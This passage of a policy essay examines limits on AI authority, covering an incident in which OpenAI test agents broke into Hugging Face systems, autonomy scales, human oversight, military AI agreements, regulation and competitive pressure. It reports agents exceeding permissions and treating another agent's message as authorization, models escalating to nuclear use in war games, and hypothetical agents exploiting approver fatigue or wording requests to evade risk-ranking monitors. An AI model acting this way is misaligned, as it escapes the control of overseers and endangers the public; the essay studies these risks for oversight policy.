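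The incident also suggests that an agent's behavior depends partly on how people run it. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These safeguards combine instructions that affect a model's behavior with checks on what it can do, so the result does not show that limiting access would be enough on its own.

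The agents' own choices also mattered. Some found out what the others were doing, judged it unethical and refused to join in. One hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face but went ahead after another agent told it to, treating the message as permission although no person had given any. Agents with similar opportunities behaved differently, which is a reason to keep working on alignment even if better confinement would have stopped them all.

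Hugging Face's response is evidence that defenders can use AI too. Its AI-assisted monitoring helped detect the intrusion, and AI agents worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first did not help because their safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers. It stopped the activity within days, but only after the intruding agents had spent a weekend moving through its systems. That was fast enough to limit the damage to a website, but it might not be fast enough for a power grid. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) notes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or grid could have been much worse.

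The agents came nowhere near the takeover that Bostrom describes. They gained access temporarily, but there is no sign that they had a long-term plan or could have resisted a determined shutdown. Amodei thinks that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could do catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet by controlling huge numbers of other people's computers. He presents this as a worry rather than a calculation, and it depends on defences improving more slowly than the agents do.

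For a determined agent on a poorly guarded network, s is clearly not close to zero. Nobody has comparable evidence for a well-guarded grid whose most dangerous equipment is physically separate. Joshua Saxe, one of the specialists in Stokel-Walker's article, said OpenAI should probably have air-gapped its test. OpenAI has since isolated its testing systems more strictly, paused some of its training, and begun teaching its models to stop when a task is impossible.

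## Where is AI's authority limited today, and does human oversight work?

A power company can decide how much its own AI agent may do, even though it cannot control how carefully other firms confine theirs. It can bar the agent from some decisions, such as which districts lose power in a shortage. It can limit the agent's permissions, so that the agent moves ten megawatts at a time and has no access to the relays. It can have an operator approve each action, or let operators interrupt the agent while it works. It can also keep enough trained staff and working equipment to run the grid manually without the agent.

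These limits fail in different ways. A narrow permission still holds when nobody is watching. Approval and interruption work only if a person notices that something is wrong, and a fallback works only if the staff remember how to use it. Government rules for weapons and infrastructure rely heavily on human oversight.

### A scale of autonomy

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the role that remains for the user, whereas Mitchell and her colleagues graded agents by how much the model decides.

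| Level | The user's role | What the user can still do | On the power grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Direct all the work | An operator plans the switching and asks the agent to check one step |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edit the plan and take over any task | The operator and the agent divide the night's studies between them |
| 3 | Consultant | Give advice, ask for changes, pause the agent | The agent plans the switching and asks which customers matter most |
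| 4 | Approver | Accept or refuse when the agent gets stuck or needs a signature | The agent runs the grid and asks before it cuts off a district |
| 5 | Observer | Read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent runs the grid and the operator watches |

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from an agent's capability and tools. Requiring approval does not change what an action does. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself, whoever authorised it. If an operator approves an order that overloads a transformer, the transformer is still just as hard to replace. Closed decisions and narrow permissions are therefore not part of the scale, and a company can combine them with any level. The scale also leaves out the manual fallback, which the company would need most at level 5, where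 its staff would get the least practice.

At Level 4, an agent does most of the work but a person still has the final say, so many companies will find it attractive. Feng and colleagues recommend it for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. They worry that users will lose interest and approve requests without reading them, and that a misaligned agent could exploit this by gradually asking for riskier actions. The agent must also recognise which of its actions are serious enough to need approval. On a grid, it would be safer for engineers to list those actions themselves and have separate software enforce the list.

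The same essay proposes *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give an outside body an agent and evidence that it operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certificate would cover one set of tools in one setting, so giving the agent a new tool would mean renewing it. To measure the level, testers would first run the agent alone and then add human help until it succeeded often enough. This test measures how much help an agent needs to do its job, which can differ greatly from how much supervision it needs to be safe. For example, an agent that could black out a city without help would still need close supervision.

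A certificate would also have to specify who the user is, because Feng and colleagues allow the user to be another AI. During the break-in at Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents took a message from another agent as permission. An agent like that could hold a level 4 certificate without a person ever approving its actions.

### Weapons and military decisions

The best-known limit on AI's authority concerns nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use them, and both governments said so in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement was a statement of intent, with no inspections or penalties, and it covered only the final decision. An AI could still interpret the radar data or draft the options a president chooses from. During a false alarm in 1980, people controlled the decision, but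 the computers they relied on gave them false information.

Rules for other weapons are looser. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as reissued in 2023, called for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not require a person to approve each strike.

The United States and China returned to the subject in 2026. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the list of results that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published after Xi's visit to Washington in September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could stop an accident from becoming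 a war, but it does not limit what either side lets AI do.

In November, Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described an agreement about military AI in a television interview. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement.

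The first of these rules would require a person to be involved each time a drone picked a target, while the last would let a general approve an operation once and leave a thousand targets to machines. Bessent did not define "involved" or "major", and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

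The other accounts are vaguer. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons is narrower than anything Bessent claimed, but both governments put it in writing.

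### A limit set by the supplier

A company that makes an AI model can also limit its use by contract. Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US Defense Department on terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this timeline, based on a court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th. The following week he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and his department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

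Two courts have since reached different results because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked a government-wide ban, but her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) explains. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. Anthropic said it refused because AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

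Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, so the exclusion remained in effect.

The appeals court took seriously the possibility that an over-restricted model might cause a military operation to fail by shutting down partway through. This is a fair objection to some limits. For example, a grid agent that stopped halfway through a switching sequence because it reached a forbidden step could leave a district without power. A company can reduce the danger by making the agent check its permissions before it starts and by keeping an operator ready to finish the job by hand. A limit in a supplier's contract is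 harder to maintain, because it no longer protects anyone once the customer finds a supplier without one.

### Electricity and other infrastructure

The European Union has the most detailed written rules. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as *high-risk* if it serves as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water, or in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Developers of such systems must manage known risks, keep technical records, build in automatic logging and show that the systems are accurate and secure.

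Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for anomalies, interpret their output, override them and stop them safely. The organisation using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the article would rule out an observer who cannot intervene, but it does not require a particular level. A utility could comply at level 4, or perhaps at level 5 if the off-switch is good enough.

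None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for infrastructure, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. The Act also mostly exempts systems already in use on the starting date unless their design changes significantly. A European utility that connected an agent to its breakers tomorrow would have to obey ordinary electricity and cybersecurity law, but it would not have to comply with Article 14 until December 2027, and might not have to then if the agent's design had not changed significantly.

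Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is in force but requires much less. If an AI system controls all or part of a critical facility, the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognised standards, such as the framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The deployer may write the policy after deploying the system, and the Act does not require anyone to approve the system's actions. Its main purpose is to restrict the government's power to limit private use of computers. The guidance for operators from CISA and its partners is more specific but not binding.

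### Do people notice when automation is wrong?

People who watch a reliable machine tend to stop looking closely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related failures. *Complacency* means checking an automatic system too little, which happens when other tasks compete for a person's attention. *Automation bias* means relying on a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence, and so following a bad recommendation or missing a problem the machine did not flag. Both affect experts and novices, and simple practice or training does not remove them.

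Control rooms provide the conditions for complacency because operators have several things to watch at once. An agent that has run a grid well for a year may be the hardest to supervise, since its record gives the operator a good reason to attend to something else. According to NASA training slides, a more automated system helps more when it works but causes worse trouble when it fails, partly because people have lost track of what is going on. The slides suggest that a system should show its workings so that operators can keep up.

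Lawmakers have tended to assume that oversight works. Walter (2023) criticised the draft AI Act for not considering human error in supervising AI. In one online experiment Walter cites, participants could not identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Article 14 of the adopted Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but if training does not remove the bias, reminding them of it may not help much. Walter would use human monitors only in jobs where they are proven to prevent harm.

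*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) makes the most developed case against such policies. Green examined 41 of them and found that they ask people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do well. The policies can also make matters worse, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that an official will catch its mistakes, and when the official does not, both the agency and the seller can blame the official. Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

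Green wrote about government algorithms, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge has no quick way to check that kind of estimate. A grid operator can sometimes use a thermometer or a second simulation to find out within minutes that the agent was wrong. But an operator who gets only the agent's own summary is in much the same position as the judge.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it work without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, which is sensible when a programmer can undo a bad change but would be less so if the agent controlled circuit breakers.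 Anthropic has also reported that users approve 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so it is unclear from this figure how many approvals were careless.

### What one reviewer can catch

Even a careful reviewer may not have time to read every request. Suppose the power company's agent makes 2,000 requests a day, and 2 of them are harmful. Reading each for 30 seconds would take nearly 17 hours. If one operator checks a random one in five, the reading takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the operator judges 90% of the checked requests correctly, the checks stop about 18% of the harmful requests (0.2 × 0.9). On average, 1.64 harmful requests still get through each day, or about 600 a year.

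The company could instead have a second AI rank the requests by risk, and the operator spend the same working time on the 100 riskiest, at two minutes each.

| Method | Reviewing time a day | Harmful requests stopped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read all 2,000 for 30 seconds each | 16 hours 40 minutes | 90% |
| Read a random 400 for 30 seconds each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18% |
| Read the riskiest 100 for two minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 81%, if the ranking puts 90% of harmful requests in the top 100 |

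The last row assumes that the operator is right 90% of the time, although two minutes should allow a better judgment than 30 seconds. The result depends far more on the ranking than on the operator's accuracy. If the agent learned to word harmful requests so that only 10% of them reached the top 100, the operator would stop 9% of the harm, which is worse than checking at random. Some random checks are therefore worth keeping even with a good ranking. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

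False alarms cause a different problem. If the operator also wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests, checking 400 a day means about 40 needless refusals, compared with one harmful request stopped roughly every three days. Managers will hear about the needless refusals every day but rarely see a disaster the operator prevented. This gives the operator a strong reason to become more lenient.

The California grid operator's AI programs check 500 or more outage requests each night. A person would need over four hours to read them all at 30 seconds each, so the people who hold the veto there probably rely on the programs to point out the difficult cases. Because the requests are for the next day, there is time for a second look, which there would not be if an agent were switching breakers in real time.

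Narrow permissions can make approval much more useful. If engineers can show that 1,950 of the 2,000 requests are small and reversible, the agent can carry them out within fixed limits without asking. The operator can then spend the same 3 hours and 20 minutes on the other 50, which allows four minutes for each. This works only if most of the potential for serious harm is in those 50, and somebody has to establish that before the agent starts work and again whenever its tools change.

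### War games with language models

A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons would face one request, not 2,000, so volume is not the problem. The quality of the AI's advice matters more, and several researchers have tested it by having language models play war games.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with five models, including GPT-4. In each simulation, a single model controlled eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old.

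*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to the same kind of game substantially reduced escalation, and concludes that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. The result weakens the claim that language models are inherently prone to escalation. It also means the advice a commander gets may depend on how someone else set up the model months earlier.

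In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate game with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. They then announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without seeing each other's choice. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without numbers to show which were more extreme.

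Payne also simulated accidents by having the game occasionally replace a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model was told it was an accident.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

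Each model played only 14 times, counting games against itself twice, so one game changes a figure by about seven percentage points. The ranking in the last column is also misleading, because only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model picked any of the eight options that involved conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting position, in 6.9% of moves.

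GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, often threatening stronger action than it took. With defeat near, it chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the games cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

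These games are weak evidence of what a model would do with real weapons. Every game had a winner, which may have encouraged the models to treat concessions as losing moves. Payne did not have people play the same games for comparison, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

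The results matter more for a leader who has to approve an AI's plan. A model that gave restrained advice in unhurried exercises might give very different advice in a crisis, when there is least time to question it, and its wording might not reveal the change. GPT-5.2, for example, described its nuclear campaign as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". Payne's models acted as leaders, not advisers, so the games did not test whether a person who read that description would have rejected the plan.

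## Would limits on authority survive competition?

A power company that strictly limits what its AI agent may do could lose customers to a rival that does not, and its directors may question whether it still needs human operators. Limiting AI's authority as a strategy depends on the limits lasting through years of such pressure, even after the AI has become so good that most human approvals seem like a waste of time.

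### AI that only advises

The strictest limit would let AI advise but never act. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed this as an alternative to the alignment research of the institute where Yudkowsky worked. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. He called such a program a *tool*. It calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and displays the answer, whereas an agent would also carry out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually leave out that last step, even in an AI far cleverer than people. He saw no reason for a tool to trick anyone, since it would have no goal that the trick could serve.

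Some people objected that developers would build agents anyway to get ahead of one another. Karnofsky answered that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent for gain would not apply alignment theory either, so society would need security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents. This is a fair reply to alignment researchers, but it implies that AI will remain a tool only if somebody enforces that limit.

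The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outperform tools and that people would choose them, partly because waiting for humans causes delay. Suppose an operator needs one minute to approve a switching plan. If the agent takes ten minutes to prepare the plan, dropping approval makes the process 1.1 times as fast. If a better agent prepares it in ten seconds, dropping approval makes the process seven times as fast. The operator still takes one minute, but with the faster agent, her approval slows the process much more in relative terms.

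People who work with AI may also stop improving its results. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced mouse click.

His other argument is that being able to act makes an AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which software to use will learn more efficiently than one that cannot. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. This holds only if the agent learns when to hold back, and it does not show that the agent would be as safe.

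AI companies have mostly done what Branwen predicted. The language models of the early 2020s mainly answered questions, and the same companies now sell agents built on newer models. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that they do this because it makes business sense. But Branwen acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents, though "the pressure will always be there".

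In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected highly capable AI to take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some of these services would develop new ones, so AI could improve quickly without any single system pursuing broad goals. Some services could be agents, as long as their tasks had limits.

Drexler thinks competition will push people to hand fast tactical decisions to AI, such as guiding a missile or trading shares, but not slow strategic ones. A power company has years to decide where to build a transmission line. An AI good enough to make an excellent decision could instead offer a list of excellent options. The company's directors could choose from the list in little time, so they have little reason to give up the choice.

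Many decisions on a grid fall in between, such as which power plants to run this afternoon. A director who picks from an AI's list also depends on what the list includes. Branwen reports the worry that an AI's summary of a plan may omit a drawback that matters to people. Drexler accepts that AI services could help someone build a dangerous agent, but he expects defenders to have powerful services of their own by then.

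### Two designs from 2025

Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most cited AI researchers, wants to build a very capable AI that has no aims. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it a *Scientist AI*. It would form theories to explain its data and use them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Scientists could use it for research, including on how to build more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a *guardrail* on other AI. If an AI agent managing a power grid proposed to open a breaker, the guardrail would estimate how likely this was to cause a blackout and block the action if the risk was too high.

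*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes two features of training that are meant to keep the AI from acquiring aims. The training data separates "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the AI learns to explain what people say they want rather than imitate it. The training also never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. To be dangerous, the predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training pushes it to do so. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce such a predictor.

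If the assumptions hold, the design would provide a monitor for other AI systems, and the monitor itself would be very unlikely to be misaligned. It would not stop people from misusing honest predictions. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from Bengio's non-profit, adds that the proof does not cover isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agents built around the predictor. The paper specifies what the data labelling must achieve but does not give a finished method.

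Developers could not train the predictor with reinforcement learning on real-world results, which is how they now make agents useful. Using it as a guardrail would also mean running a second AI alongside the agent. LawZero says there is no trade-off between safety and accuracy, but companies that buy an agent want it to do work as well as make accurate forecasts. LawZero has also raised only a little over $35 million in total, which is small by the industry's standards.

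In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would allow agents unless they combine high autonomy, high generality (the ability to do many kinds of task) and high intelligence. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant might be autonomous and general but not very capable, and a highly intelligent system for answering questions might be general but passive.

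Aguirre wants the law to discourage developers from combining all three. If a system that combined them caused harm, its developer would have to pay even if the developer had not been careless (*strict liability*), and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. Developers of systems that lacked one of the properties would be liable only if they were at fault. He would also cap the computing power used for AI, to prevent superintelligence.

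Under this scheme the power company could buy a superhuman controller that only balances loads, or a brilliant adviser that cannot touch the equipment. It probably could not find anyone willing to sell it a highly capable agent that did everything its operators do. The aim is to prevent the kind of AI that could most easily replace people or take power from them. Misuse and job losses would remain. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, says cures for diseases would also take longer to arrive and calls this "a real cost". Aguirre thinks the wait is worth it because most people could still enjoy the benefits later, though some people who are dying now would not live to receive them.

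The boundaries would also be hard to enforce. In an afternoon, a customer could make a passive adviser autonomous by connecting it to a simple program that carries out whatever it recommends. The law would have to hold that customer liable as well as the developer.

### A game between two companies

Suppose two power companies, North and South, sell electricity in the same region. Each makes $10 million a year while its operators approve everything its AI agent does. A company that stops requiring approval saves $3 million in wages and delays. Its agent also trades faster, which lets the company cut prices and take $6 million of profit from its rival. But it also takes on a 1% chance each year of causing a blackout that would cost it $500 million, an average of $5 million a year.

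The table shows yearly profits in millions of dollars. If both companies remove approval, the profits they take from each other cancel out.

| | South keeps approval | South removes approval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North keeps approval | North 10, South 10 | North 4, South 14 |
| North removes approval | North 14, South 4 | North 8, South 8 |

Whatever South does, North makes $4 million more by removing approval (3 + 6 − 5), and the same is true for South. So both remove it, and each makes $8 million instead of $10 million. A company that then brought approval back on its own would make $4 million. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppliers can face it too, as Anthropic did when it insisted on limits that the Pentagon would not accept.

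In this game, a company gains by removing approval if its savings and the business it wins exceed the accident costs it has to bear. Governments can change that calculation in several ways, including by making the company liable for all the damage. Suppose the blackout would cost the region $2 billion. If the company had to pay all of it, its average accident cost would rise from $5 million to $20 million a year, and it would lose $11 million a year by removing approval. But a company worth $500 million cannot pay $2 billion, so the law would also have to require insurance for the full amount. The insurer would then have a reason to check how the company supervises its agent.

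A fine of more than $4 million a year would deter companies from dropping approval if inspectors always caught offenders. If they caught a company only one year in four, the fine would have to exceed $16 million. A rule that made both companies keep approval would return each to $10 million, so each might welcome it as long as it also bound the other. The two might even keep approval without a rule, since each could threaten to drop it if the other did, but that would be much harder among fifty companies.

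Making approval cheaper would also help. Suppose the operators reviewed only the riskiest actions, or a trustworthy guardrail did most of the checking, so that removing approval saved $1 million and won $2 million of business. The company would then lose $2 million by removing it (1 + 2 − 5).

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that costly errors will make companies keep their controls. In this game, that holds only if the average cost of accidents is above $9 million. That is plausible for an unreliable agent, but the cost falls as agents improve. If the yearly risk of a blackout fell to 0.1%, the average cost to the whole region would be $2 million, less than the $3 million that approval costs, and removing approval would make sense for everyone. The danger comes earlier, when an agent is reliable enough for its owner to profit from removing approval, but accidents would still cost the region more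 than approval does.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. People influence institutions openly by voting and by choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because little gets done without them. The researchers think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. If AI did most of the work, a government could collect its taxes from AI companies and would have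 less reason to care what citizens wanted.

The power company might begin by letting an agent forecast demand, because it does this better than the staff. Later the agent trades electricity and decides which plants to run, and the company stops training operators for jobs that will soon disappear. The regulator starts using AI to review the company's filings, because no person can keep up with them. Data centres outbid households for electricity, and a government that depends on taxes from those data centres is slow to object. Each step has a sensible reason, and every agent does what its owner wants, but the region's residents end up with little say over where their electricity goes.

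In a milder version, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In a more extreme one, they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its developer's intentions is not enough, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. If they are right, people could lose control without any AI taking power it was not given, because people would remove the limits themselves.

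In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose out. He points out that even if nobody earned a wage, some people would still own the companies and machines. AI could invest their money, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He expects this to concentrate power in a few hands, which he considers a real but different danger. He sees little reason why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that if alignment is solved, the disempowerment of all humans is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

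Davidson also thinks a gradual process would leave time to respond, and that handing decisions to a truly aligned AI could be good because people are often selfish and incompetent. One of the paper's authors gave a partial reply in a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. The author argued that even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI to represent them, these AIs might not be able to solve problems in which each side's best choice leaves all sides worse off. The author was not certain whether AI diplomats would help local governments end an arms race or find more sophisticated ways to commit themselves to threats.

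The game between the power companies supports this reply, because an agent loyal to North would advise North to remove approval. Davidson's argument about ownership also assumes that governments will keep protecting the property of people whose work they no longer need. He is more convincing about who would lose first, since people who live on wages have much more to fear than people who own shares in AI companies.

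Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that accounts like this one include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow them down, such as organised resistance. He expects fear of what AI might do to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before AI can do it, and thinks this conflict could change or reverse the course of events. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Neither paper measures which force would be stronger.

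### How much people hand over

Programming is a good place to look for this pressure because agents are especially capable there. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude rewrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines of code, and one engineer supervised the work, which took 11 days. Just to read the original in that time, a person would have had to read about 100 lines a minute, eight hours a day.

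*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. One engineer led most of the work, with a team's support. That engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Reading the new code at 200 lines an hour would take one person 4,000 hours, or about two working years.

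A company that required a person to approve every line of code would find it very hard to keep up with one that did not. But these engineers gave up less control than one might infer from the numbers, because people can test a rewritten program against the old one before relying on it. A power company can test an agent in a simulation, but it has no spare grid to use if the real one fails.

Other figures show that people are still heavily involved. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. The experienced users in Anthropic's study also kept approvals on in many sessions, though they could have turned them off.

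These studies show that people hand over a great deal of work once they can easily check the result, but they don't prove that limits survive competition. If programmers step in because the AI would otherwise get stuck, they may stop when it improves. None of the studies compares a company that kept human approval with a rival that removed it, a comparison that would test the game.

### Where limits have held

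Airliners have been able to land themselves for decades, but large passenger planes still fly with two pilots. Branwen questions whether a human pilot makes a flight safer, given that human error now causes most accidents. Airlines could save money by using fewer pilots, but in 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody had adequately shown that having one pilot at the controls during the cruise would be as safe as having two. Regulators have allowed smaller crews before. Many airliners also carried a flight engineer until regulators accepted that better automation had made a crew of two safe enough.

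American rules require a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever a nuclear reactor is running. Automatic systems can shut the reactor down without human approval, but they do not replace the operator. This division of authority works because shutting down a reactor is nearly always the safe choice. An agent that runs a power grid has no equally safe option, since cutting off electricity can kill people.

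Regulators have relaxed some limits on AI's authority in medicine one task at a time. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and can refer a patient to a specialist without a doctor interpreting the images. Its developer first had to test it in a clinical trial, and the authorisation covered only that task, so it did not permit the program to choose treatments.

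In each of these fields, a regulator applies the same rules to all competitors, so a company can gain an advantage by dropping a safeguard only by breaking the law. Violations are also fairly easy to see. An inspector can tell at once whether there is a second pilot in the cockpit, but would find it much harder to tell whether an operator who approved 500 requests last night had read them.

Rival armed forces have no common regulator to hold them to the same rules. Branwen describes how the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and cites signs that the pressure of operations was leading those it had to give approval without real scrutiny. He writes that by 2019 Pentagon papers were discussing autonomous weapons whose actions people could audit only afterwards.

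## What exactly would be halted or slowed, and who would check?

To enforce a halt or slowdown in AI development, inspectors would need something very easy to check, because otherwise each developer would suspect its rivals of continuing in secret. Proposals made since 2025 differ in what they limit, where they set the limit, who checks it and what happens to anyone who breaks it.

Some proposals would halt development. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban in October 2025. A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* what a treaty for such a ban might look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban in US law (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’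 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

The heads of two leading American developers want a slowdown instead. In September 2026 Amodei published three steps towards one, and on 30 November he added five principles for legislation. The same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people.

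| Proposal | What it limits | Where the limit lies | Who checks | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | No figure; the ban lasts until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Draft treaty | Large training runs, and research into better methods | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, monitoring above 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors and a joint technical body | Sanctions, then other action to stop the project |
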